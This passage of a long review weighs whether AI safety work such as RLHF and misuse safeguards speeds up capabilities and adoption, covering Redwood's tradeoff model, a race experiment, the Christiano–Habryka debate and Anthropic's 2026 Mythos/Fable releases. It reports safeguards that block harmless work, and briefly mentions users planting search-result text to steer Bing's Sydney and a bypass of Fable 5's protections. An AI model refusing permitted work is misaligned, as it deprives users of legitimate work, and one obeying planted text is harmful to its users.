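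Pinter, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, asked leading AI models for plausible values to use in the economic model. Their central answers implied little diversion for now. This method makes the assumptions explicit, but it provides very weak evidence about real agents.

### Cheaper safety and a larger budget

All these models assume that the developer weighs safety against other things and then chooses. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines when that assumption is fair. It distinguishes two ways to get more safety from a developer. Researchers can increase the safety gained from a given loss of usefulness, or someone can persuade the developer to sacrifice more usefulness, which Redwood calls increasing the developer's safety budget.

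In an invented example, a developer will give up at most 9 units of usefulness and can choose from three measures.

| Measure | Usefulness lost | Risk removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring AI agents inside the company | 4 | 6 |
| Testing new models for longer before using them | 6 | 5 |
| Refusing more kinds of request | 5 | 1 |

With a budget of 9, the best combination the developer can afford is monitoring and refusals, which together remove 7 units of risk. If research cuts the cost of monitoring from 4 to 3, the developer can afford monitoring and longer testing instead, which together remove 11. Raising the budget to 10 has the same effect.

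Redwood thinks this picture fits two situations. One is a "rushed reasonable developer" that shares the safety researchers' beliefs and values but can't slow down, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. The other is a developer that cares less about the risks but makes concessions to people who do, such as employees who might otherwise quit, and lets them choose the measures. In both, whoever picks the measures wants as much safety as the safety budget allows. Even capability research can raise the reasonable developer's budget, because a larger lead makes it easier to spare time for safety. Redwood expects this effect to be weaker than it sounds, since advances soon spread to other companies.

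This model fails when the developer is trying to satisfy outsiders with different ideas about what counts as safe. Suppose a regulator in the example looks only at refusals. The developer spends 5 units, removes 1 unit of risk and stops. Making monitoring cheaper changes nothing, and the developer may just spend a larger budget on more refusals. Redwood gives similar examples with employees, governments and outside assessors who have to justify their conclusions to an audience. The choice of measure then depends on how easy it is to explain and verify and on who happens to like it, as well as on its cost.

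A legal limit on total risk would correct developers' incentives, because they would look for the cheapest way to meet it. Redwood doubts that such a limit will be imposed, because it expects developers to run risks so high that a government that believed the risk estimates would take much more drastic action. A limit would also invite risk compensation, since a company that aimed to stay just under it could use every improvement in safety technology to offset the risk of more capability.

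### A laboratory race

Experiments can at least show how people behave under similar incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who went furthest won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they tied.

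Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback, in which a winning or tied player lost everything. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The prize strongly tempts players to choose Unsafe, even with the 90% maximum. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe each earn 9 units from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step and earns 110.4 units, with a 10% chance of losing them, for an expected payoff of about 99. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only 6.8.

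Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People in the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about equally often, and a separate measure of their willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later. It chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. (A caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and regressions agree on this one.)

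The game's results suggest that risk compensation is partial at most. Cutting the maximum risk from 90% to 60% led to no more Unsafe play, and cutting it to 10% led to somewhat more. To cancel out the drop from 60% to 10%, players would have had to choose Unsafe six times as often, which was impossible because they already chose it frequently. The game therefore limits how much players can compensate, as if they were companies that can't buy any more performance. It doesn't test what people would do if a safety improvement made a new and more dangerous option available.

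The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In another, which accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Being behind was associated with more Unsafe choices mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, and that result was significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis.

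The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they acknowledge that the links may not be causal. Every group faced the same competition, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without a rival. The setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The choices of people playing briefly online for small sums are also weak evidence of how company boards would behave. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which leading language models played the same game, reports that the models used more extreme strategies than people did, but the models' choices are even weaker evidence about boards.

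### Predictions about real developers

Nobody can observe the chance of a catastrophe, so nobody can directly test whether safety work raises or lowers it. It is easier to check whether developers behave as the models assume.

If risk compensation is happening, a developer that had been holding something back for safety reasons should release it, or widen access, soon after the relevant safeguard improves. Developers held back by a shortage of chips or money should respond much less. Internal records of why a company delayed a release would be the best evidence, but outsiders rarely see them. Under the race models, the response should also be stronger when a close rival is ready to take the lead. The experiment is a reason to check whether companies shorten their testing after a rival has visibly done so.

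Tsoy's model could be tested on businesses that buy AI services. If the model is right, customers will cut back on their own safeguards when their provider improves its safeguards, and the accident rate will stay level or fall. Redwood's argument could be tested by comparing the measures companies adopt with those that safety researchers think offer the most protection for the cost. If companies consistently prefer measures that are easy to show to a regulator, making other measures cheaper won't do much to spread them.

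Cohen and Einav's test could also apply to AI. A safeguard against biological misuse doesn't prevent fraud, just as a seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians. If better biology safeguards lead a company to release a stronger model sooner, some of the resulting harm should be of kinds that those safeguards don't cover.

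## Deployment records: did these techniques speed adoption?

RLHF began as a safety team's experiment and was used in a record-breaking consumer product little more than five years later. People who worry about AI risk still disagree about how much of the product's success RLHF caused, and about whether someone else would soon have developed the technique anyway.

### From a safety project to a product

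Paul Christiano first wrote about training AI systems on human judgements in 2015. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because the consequences of a system's actions are hard to judge, and because a capable system might behave well only until it could do serious harm. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that he wanted researchers to work on those problems, but that before 2017 most of the people he talked to thought the approach was impractical for more mundane reasons, chiefly the expense. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* explains part of the difficulty. One set of labelled pictures can train many image classifiers, whereas people's ratings of one system's decisions may be of little use for training another.

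The first experiments suggested that training AI with human feedback would take a manageable amount of people's time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without the usual scoring rule. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach some new behaviours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* presents this as the work of its safety team and a step towards safe AI that can learn human goals. It also shows that OpenAI noticed the technique's practical usefulness from the beginning, because it reports that human feedback produced a more elegant backflip than a scoring rule that researchers had spent two hours writing by hand.

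The stated motive was much the same in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a DeepMind research agenda on how to create agents that act as their users intend.

Moving to language models took longer than Christiano had hoped. A prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI researcher, started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team and polished the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of its members then began applying it to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT. Christiano left in early 2021.

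He went this far for a safety reason. He thought researchers could not work productively on harder alignment problems until someone had built the basic solution and seen where it failed. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate before a human judge, also need a way to learn from costly human evaluations.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch. By the same estimate, it had about 13 million visitors a day that month, more than double the December figure. These numbers came from a web analytics firm rather than OpenAI's records, but no one seriously disputes that growth was very fast.

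### Did RLHF make ChatGPT viable?

Christiano wrote his defence of RLHF in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that the technique was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder methods could fix many of the obvious problems. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this baffling. As far as he could tell, RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, so he credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

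ChatGPT also used a newer and more capable model than GPT-3, called GPT-3.5. OpenAI had trained it to converse with the public, whereas GPT-3 was mainly a service for software developers. Christiano thought that this conversational training, the ease of trying ChatGPT, and two years of progress that the public had not noticed explained most of the excitement. In his view, supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

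Comparing two other OpenAI models comes closer to testing that claim. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers. For text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, it added reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. A commenter who had worked with these models most days for about a year noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002, and a much less obvious one from 002 to 003. Someone else, who had been unimpressed by 002 in small Turing tests, found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out.

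The comparison between 002 and 003 has several weaknesses. OpenAI may have trained the two on different data or improved 003 in other ways. More importantly, the imitation data for 002 seems to have included the model's own answers that human reviewers had rated highest. Some people call training on such answers a form of RLHF. The difference between the models therefore mostly reflects what reinforcement learning adds once a developer has human ratings. Without research on human feedback, 002 might not have existed either.

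The effect of the chat interface is just as hard to separate from the effect of the training, because OpenAI changed the interface, the price, the underlying model and the training within a short time. One commenter thought that a chatbot built from imitation and clever prompts would have impressed journalists and investors about as much, which may be right. A longer memory for earlier parts of the conversation may also have made ChatGPT seem more coherent. RLHF may have been part of the reason OpenAI was willing to give the public a free chatbot, in which case it deserves some of the credit for the interface.

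Habryka thought Microsoft had supplied a better test in February 2023, when its Bing chatbot, known by its internal name Sydney, was hostile to some users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation instead of RLHF. Habryka called the result "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

But nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney. If Microsoft did use imitation, it may have done so badly. One commenter said that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while 002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA, both trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, did not. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation, though he doubted it. Sydney also searched the web, and some users planted text in its search results to steer it. ChatGPT couldn't be steered this way because it couldn't search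 at the time. Microsoft kept the chatbot online and limited the length of conversations, the sort of crude fix Christiano had in mind.

These comparisons give Christiano reasonable support on the quality of a typical answer, but they are weaker evidence against Habryka's view on bad answers. Gwern argued that average scores on tame test questions are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when people try to abuse it. Another commenter guessed that RLHF improves good responses only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. A user can generate five answers and ignore all but the best, but a large company that puts its name on a public chatbot can't ignore the bad ones, so a small average improvement might still have decided whether a product was fit to release.

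### Would someone else have developed it?

Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, safety researchers are responsible only for how much sooner RLHF arrived because of them. Habryka doubted that it would have arrived without them. When ChatGPT was released, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had set up its own RLHF system, and much of its staff had come from OpenAI. Habryka put the interval between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half. It was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument, although OpenAI had released InstructGPT in between.

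Christiano replied that RLHF was certain to happen eventually, and that his team had started before it mattered much commercially. He believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, and wanted to make useful things, so Christiano expected that he would have found RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka found the example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if people had argued against it. Independent RLHF teams at other organisations would have been more convincing to Habryka.

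The teams that other companies set up after 2022 can't settle the question, because they could copy a famous success and use methods that OpenAI and DeepMind had published years earlier. An unconnected team that was already close to a working system in 2021 would be much better evidence.

Christiano also had a general reason to expect a small effect. Safety researchers are few, they aren't trying to speed up capabilities, and each extra person working on the same problem at the same time adds less. He acknowledged that the details of a particular case could outweigh this. RLHF is a good candidate for such a case, since a few people chose to work on a problem that most of the field had dismissed.

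Critics argued that the safety team's work on RLHF either achieved nothing, because others would have developed it anyway, or made the team responsible for the acceleration. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner. That is a fair reply, but it also means that the work made any harm from RLHF happen sooner.

Christiano conceded that most of the safety research that was supposed to build on RLHF didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected ideas such as debate to become interesting with Curie, a small version of GPT-3, but was wrong by a factor of about 100. He therefore thought the most compelling argument against his work was that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods suited to smaller models.

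### From ten billion dollars to weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities across the whole industry, including money that Google would move within its own budget. Christiano first took this as a claim about investment in OpenAI and found it unreasonable.

To check his $10 billion figure, Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside large ones. He thought the total could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that half of this variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. His figure would be 8–20% of that, which seemed reasonable to him for the biggest AI product in years.

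Christiano then compared the $10 billion with the total:

$$\frac{10}{500}=2\%,\qquad\frac{10}{200}=5\%$$

He said he would probably agree to an increase of that size. He guessed it could bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the extra investment lasted only a year.

Christiano didn't show how he got from percentages to weeks, but a simple calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose progress depends only on the level of investment, which grows at a steady continuous rate g per year. If investment is permanently higher by a fraction x, it reaches every future level earlier by

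$$\text{years gained}=\frac{\ln(1+x)}{g}$$

If investment doubles every year, g is 0.69, so an extra 2% of investment gains about 1.5 weeks and an extra 5% gains 3.7 weeks. Diminishing returns would bring these figures down towards Christiano's. If investment grows by only 30% a year, the same increases gain about 4 and 10 weeks, because investment would take longer to reach the same level without the boost.

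Habryka expected a speedup of 8–16 weeks. He thought the additional money would speed up general AI three to five times as much per dollar as average, since more of it would go to companies aiming directly at that goal. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka then raised the estimate to account for the chance that ChatGPT had started a much fiercer race, and for further investment that the first round would attract.

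| What the estimate covers | Who made it | Time gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| 2–5% more investment for one year | Christiano | Under 1 week |
| 2–5% more investment in total | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| ChatGPT's extra investment and its effect on the race | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

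The top and bottom rows describe different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Christiano's "few days" covers only his own contribution. He guessed that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period, and 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. Habryka's estimate covers the speedup from a whole product. Crediting half of that speedup to RLHF leaves 4–8 weeks, and the share due to safety researchers is smaller still if others would have developed RLHF soon afterwards.

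The estimate of extra investment also depends on when the public would otherwise have discovered how good language models had become. Christiano expected this to happen by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year and GPT-4 would have done the same, then ChatGPT is responsible for only about $3 billion of extra spending, plus whatever followed from having it early.

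The inputs were also guesses. One commenter thought the investment total was much too high. If a large technology company spent $50 billion on AI in a year, paid people $300,000 on average and spent twice as much on equipment as on salaries, it would have about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a workforce of only 100,000 to 200,000. He suggested $50 billion for all the large companies together. With that figure, Habryka's total becomes $150 billion, and Habryka's $10 billion is nearly 7% of it. Habryka raised his own estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after seeing the UBS figures.

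Christiano had another objection, which he later partly withdrew. He argued that so many things affected AI investment, including Google's decisions, better chips and the existence of OpenAI, that crediting each with $10 billion would add up to far more than the actual variation. But when effects are independent, their variances add up rather than their sizes. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Credit can also exceed the total when several causes are all necessary. If a company needed both of its founders, each made the difference between the whole company and nothing.

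### Stored-up progress

Christiano argued that holding back RLHF would have delayed AI progress less than it seemed. People would have underestimated AI for longer, which would have slowed progress at first, but progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they discovered what the models could do. He called the hidden progress an "overhang".

Suppose the ability of the best models starts at zero and rises by 10 points a year, and that without RLHF users can draw on only half of it. After three years, products would perform at 15 points instead of 30. If developers then adopted RLHF, products would jump from 15 to 40 in the fourth year. With RLHF from the start, they would have risen from 30 to 40 that year.

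This example depends on the assumption that developers keep improving their models at the same rate even when the products are poor. If poor products attract less money, the models improve more slowly too, and there is less hidden ability to release. Christiano thought such a slowdown would also be partly temporary, because companies that start from a low level of spending can raise it quickly later. He would rather see transformative AI arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion. He also believed that most effective safety work would happen when researchers had systems close to being dangerous, since only those would show the problems worth studying. He expected these effects to cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of a delay.

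The argument depends on a later rush, and one commenter objected that people could use the delay to agree not to rush. The commenter also doubted that more advanced AI would make alignment work easier on balance, since reckless developers would have it too and people would have more reason to distrust it. Habryka worried mainly about the number of competitors. With both Google and Microsoft committed to AI, he expected regulation to be harder to pass and the race to be less cautious. Someone replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that a sudden wave of impressive products might lead the public to favour regulation.

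The harm also depends on which weeks are lost. In a footnote added later, Christiano wrote that bringing a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week was not a major harm, because so little work was going into reducing AI risk in 2018. If the wakeup and everything after it happen a week earlier, the lost week comes from the quiet period before the wakeup. Habryka's extra investment would be worse, because it would shorten the period after the wakeup, when many more people are working on the problem. So even if they agreed on the number of weeks, they could reasonably disagree about the harm.

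Christiano compared withholding useful alignment methods to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. That opposition might keep taxes down, but the remaining taxes do more damage. The comparison works best if the withheld methods would also have made the AI in use safer.

### A model held back for its safeguards

Anthropic's 2026 releases show more directly how safeguards affect access. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations so they could fix their software, but did not plan to release this version generally. It wrote that safeguards had to get better at blocking the most dangerous outputs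 before people could safely use models of this class on a large scale. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less risky model.

On 22 May, Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Anthropic had still not released such a model to the public because no company, including Anthropic, had strong enough safeguards. It released one on 9 June, and *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to everyone and passed requests on some dangerous topics to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted and went to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers.

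Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the timing of the Mythos-class model's public release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to a public release.

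Anthropic has kept the arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, again describes one model underlying both. According to the announcement, Fable's strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology allow Anthropic to make it "available to all users". Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

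Fable 5's safeguards seem to have widened access without making the model more capable. They left it weaker than Mythos 5 in some fields but let Anthropic sell it to the public, which gave the company a strong commercial reason to develop them quickly. Risk compensation also predicts this sequence, in which added safeguards lead to wider release.

Other explanations remain possible. The release came only 18 days after the statement that no company's safeguards were good enough. Anthropic may have been close to finishing its new safeguards in May, or it may have become willing to accept weaker ones. Nolan pointed out that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch. Competition was another incentive, since Anthropic had predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might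 release them without safeguards against misuse. Fable 5 was also a new model, so it might not have been ready for the public much earlier anyway. Test results for the safeguards from before and after 22 May would help show which explanation is right.

If Anthropic would otherwise have waited until a rival released something comparable, the safeguards brought public access forward by months. If commercial pressure would have forced a release in June anyway, the safeguards made the release safer but didn't speed it up.

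The US government soon made safeguards a condition of access as well. It imposed export controls in June after someone found a way around Fable 5's protections, and Anthropic had to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the models returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the bypass in over 99% of cases. A company in that position can't sell its best model until it fixes the safeguard, whatever its customers think of it.

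The same safeguards reduce adoption among some specialists. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because finding a flaw in order to fix it takes the same skills as finding it in order to attack. Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks, which the company grants after vetting them. Applicants have to wait, however, and someone with a harmless purpose but no suitable employer may find it hard to qualify.

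Constantin reports that some users' sessions had stopped partway through a task after a harmless request. In biology, Anthropic addressed this by rewriting its classifiers' rules for everyone over several weeks, which cut blocks by 85%.

### What businesses say and what they do

Companies that sell AI believe that trust affects sales. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it also introduced safeguards for business customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that this could become the standard way to launch a model, because greater intelligence is no longer enough unless the developer also addresses customers' concerns. But Anthropic also improved the model's coding and charged 75% less for reusing information the model had already processed. If sales rose afterwards, the total would not show which change was responsible.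 The same problem applies to Fable 5.2, which costs 20% less than its predecessor and produces text up to 30% faster.

In surveys, firms say what stops them from using AI, but their answers can be a poor guide to how much adoption would rise if a barrier were removed. Suppose 300 of 1,000 surveyed firms use AI, and 280 of the 700 that don't (40%) say they worry about errors. If 210 of those 280 also say they have no use for AI, fixing the errors would win over at most 70 firms, raising adoption from 30% to at most 37%.

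Surveys of non-users can also make the effect look too small. A firm may use AI for first drafts but keep it out of its accounting because of errors. Better reliability could greatly increase that firm's use of AI without changing the adoption rate, because the firm already counts as an adopter. Firms that use AI heavily have also seen more of its mistakes, so they may complain more than firms that have never tried it. A simple comparison could then wrongly suggest that worrying about errors leads firms to adopt AI.

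To measure the effect, a researcher needs a change that reached some users and not others. The August change to Fable 5's biology safeguards comes close, because it made a large difference to biologists and very little to, say, accountants. The calculation compares the growth in use between the two groups:

$$\text{effect}=\text{growth among biologists}-\text{growth among other users}$$

If biologists' use rose by 40% in the two months after the change and other users' rose by 10%, the looser safeguards would account for about 30 percentage points, assuming the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Anthropic could check that assumption by comparing the groups' growth in the months before August. The 85% figure can't replace this calculation because it measures blocked requests, not how much more work biologists gave the model afterwards.

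Anthropic could also compare security teams it has just approved for the Cyber Verification Program with similar teams still waiting for a decision. If the approved teams moved much more of their work to Claude, that would be good evidence that the blocks had been limiting use. It would not show that safeguards reduce adoption overall, because without the safeguards Anthropic might not have offered the model to the public.

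## Surveys and disputes over what counts as safety research

Safety researchers disagree about whether they should work on techniques that may also speed up AI adoption. Sales figures and release dates can help show whether a technique had that effect, but not whether researchers should have worked on it. Some researchers want their colleagues to measure each project's effect on capability and keep it small, while others think the effect is usually too small to influence what anyone works on.

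### What alignment researchers told AE Studio

AE Studio, the firm behind *The case for a negative alignment tax*, surveyed over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% somewhat or strongly disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done". About 65% disagreed that "advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals".

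Both statements are extreme, so disagreeing with them commits a researcher to very little. Almost any useful research has some chance of advancing capabilities, and someone who thought nine in ten such projects were a mistake could still reject a ban on all of them. The answers are evidence against a consensus for a total ban, but they don't show how much acceleration the respondents would accept for a given gain in safety.

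It is also unclear whom the sample represents. The post gives no recruitment method or response rate. Funders had selected the respondents, whose views may differ from those of researchers employed by AI companies or applicants who were rejected. Even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points around the 70% figure. The answers date from 2024 at the latest, and opinions may have shifted since.

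The respondents expected more hostility to capability work than their own answers showed. If they misjudged their peers, some researchers may be keeping quiet about projects that most of their colleagues would accept. But if they were predicting the views of the whole field, they may have been right, and the people who answered may be unusually accepting of capability work.

### Measuring the side effects

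In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who study the safety of machine learning, introduced the idea of a capability externality, a safety method's side effect on general abilities such as reasoning, planning and prediction. They think researchers who claim a safety gain should measure and report this effect rather than rely on intuition. Effects on specialised abilities, such as climate modelling, don't count. The two also drew up an "x-risk sheet", a form researchers can add to a paper to discuss its effect on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

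One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples is anomaly detection, in which a model has to notice that a picture is unlike those it was trained on. Models that are more accurate on ImageNet tend to be better at this too, so a researcher can raise the detection score just by using a better image model. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random anomaly as stranger than a random normal picture. Extending the trend to 100% accuracy gives a score of only about 88%, so a perfect classifier on the trend line would still get about 12 pairs in 100 wrong. Closing that gap takes a method that raises detection above what the trend predicts, which is what Hendrycks and Mazeika mean by differential progress. Ren and colleagues later applied similar reasoning to whole benchmarks.

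Preference training such as RLHF does badly by this standard, because people prefer smarter models. Hendrycks would rather teach models ethical principles, which contain less information about how to do tasks in general. Research on adversarial robustness easily meets the standard, since hardly any of it has improved accuracy on ordinary inputs, though AdvProp did.

Hendrycks accepts that a safer system may reach the market sooner even if its capability hasn't changed, but he considers this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He also allows that safety research might one day be impossible without some gain in capability. He objects to spending years on general capabilities before starting on a safety problem.

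The forum post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues for a stricter standard, under which anyone who advances capabilities for the sake of alignment should first have "overwhelmingly convincing arguments". It is easy to claim that a result would have arrived soon anyway, and few alignment researchers have time to rebut such claims.

### The small-share reply

A commenter on that post answered with a calculation, in which:

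- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety, as a share of all AI researchers.
- B is how much they speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, relative to what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly.
- C is the harm from speeding up capabilities by a month, relative to the good from advancing safety research by a month.

The harm from side effects, as a share of the benefit from safety work, is then

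$$\frac{\text{harm}}{\text{benefit}}=A\times B\times C$$

The commenter guessed 1% or 10% for A, depending on how broadly one defines safety work, 10% for B and 10 for C. Suppose the whole safety field works for a month, advancing safety by a month. With A at 10%, it also brings capabilities forward by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 months, or about seven hours. Because C is 10, this does as much harm as 0.1 months of safety research does good, so the side effects cancel 10% of the benefit. With A at 1%, they cancel 1%.

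The commenter thought most of the disagreement was about B. Many people in the safety community seemed to put B near 100%, or closer to 1,000% for good alignment work. The second figure would mean that good safety researchers speed up capabilities ten times as much by accident as they could on purpose. C stays at 10 in the table.

| B | Benefit cancelled if A is 1% | Benefit cancelled if A is 10% |
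| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

Several corrections lowered the commenter's own estimate to about 1%. The main one was that cheaper computing, experience with products and a growing supply of skilled people speed up AI as well as research. The commenter put the share due to capability research below 30%.

Avoiding side effects also has a cost. The commenter guessed that ruling out 30% of safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety work by 30%, partly because researchers would crowd into the topics that remained. (Four times can't be literally right for a cut of that size, since it would exceed the field's whole output.)

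C is the value most likely to be out of date. It depends on how much other useful preparation is under way, because faster AI progress leaves less time for all of it. The commenter expected C to rise as the world began to respond to AI, and governments have since become much more active. If C is now 100, side effects cancel 10–100% of the benefit before the other corrections, even with B at 10%.

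The formula also assumes that extra safety research can make up for lost time. The alignment researcher Nate Soares doubts this. He imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of these in parallel, but the other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, in which every step has to wait for the one before, so hiring more people doesn't shorten them. If AGI were due in 26 years, bringing it forward by two would make success impossible, however well the other 900 person-years went. The commenter disagreed that alignment depends so heavily on sequential work and thought Soares had offered no real evidence that it does.

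The commenter thinks people who call a safety project harmful on balance usually just doubt that it improves safety. If they are right, the project wastes effort even if it has no side effects, and that would be the more important criticism.

### Rare breakthroughs

B is an average over the whole field, and a few breakthroughs may account for most of it. Suppose there are 1,000 safety projects of equal size. For 999 of them B is 2%, but the last one speeds up capabilities 80 times as much as a direct attempt would have. The average is

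$$\frac{999\times0.02+80}{1000}\approx0.10$$

This matches the commenter's guess of 10%, yet one project causes 80% of the acceleration.

This uneven spread doesn't refute the calculation, because the total is the same, but it makes B very hard to estimate. Someone who examined 100 of these projects at random would have a 90% chance of missing the outlier, and would then estimate B at 2%, a fifth of its true value.

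The average is also a poor guide to any one project. If one project in a thousand causes 80% of the side effects, and researchers could recognise it in advance, they could avoid those effects by dropping that project alone. A general rule against overlap would then be wasteful. But Hendrycks argues that a small number of projects produce most of the value in research, and the project with the largest side effects might also be among the best for safety. RLHF may be such a project, although Christiano estimated his own effect on the pace of AI at only a few tenths of a percent.

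### Four ways to classify a project

Some of these arguments continue because people classify the same project by different tests, such as its motive, its mechanism, its measured effects, or what would have happened without it. These tests can give very different answers for interpretability, the study of models' internal workings.

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned Harry Potter and the latest word is "Harry", an induction head makes "Potter" a more likely prediction. Later that year, researchers developing H3, an architecture intended to handle long texts with less computation than the standard transformer, tested earlier models of H3's type on a small artificial task based on this behaviour. Those models did badly, so the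 researchers built a layer that was better at recalling and comparing words. A small version of H3 that kept two ordinary attention layers predicted text slightly better than a transformer.

H3's designers credited the Anthropic research for the task, but they also used a similar recall task from older machine learning research. Interpretability therefore helped them diagnose the problem, while their new layer combined existing architectural ideas from outside interpretability.

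If research is classified by motive, the work on induction heads was safety research, because its aim was to understand models well enough to make them safe. But motives predict results poorly. Researchers developed pretraining mainly to improve capability, and it has also improved several measures of robustness. Motives are also hard for outsiders to check.

Explaining why one model design works can help someone create another, even though the explanation seems harmless because it leaves the model unchanged. Some prompting methods can also aid later development. Telling a model to think step by step only draws out what it can already do, but the method helped inspire the training of reasoning models.

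Hendrycks and Mazeika's approach, which compares capability with and without the safety method, suits finished techniques much better than ideas. It would have measured no externality when the interpretability researchers published, because they had no new method to test. Any effect came months later, in someone else's model.

The counterfactual test gives the most relevant answer, though a less certain one. H3's designers already had the older recall task, which exposes much the same weakness, so they would probably have found the problem without Anthropic. If so, the externality was small, but perhaps not zero.

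People can also use the counterfactual test carelessly. *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* (Cameron D., 2026) criticises the argument that capability researchers have thought about AI more thoroughly than safety researchers, so nothing a safety researcher publishes about it could be new to them. Some questions have so many interlocking parts and links to other subjects that promising lines of inquiry never run out. One of Cameron D.'s examples is economics, which changed greatly after prospect theory offered a new account of how people make risky choices. If AI design is a question of this kind, an outsider's idea may well be new to the experts.

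### The 2026 dispute over conceptual reasoning

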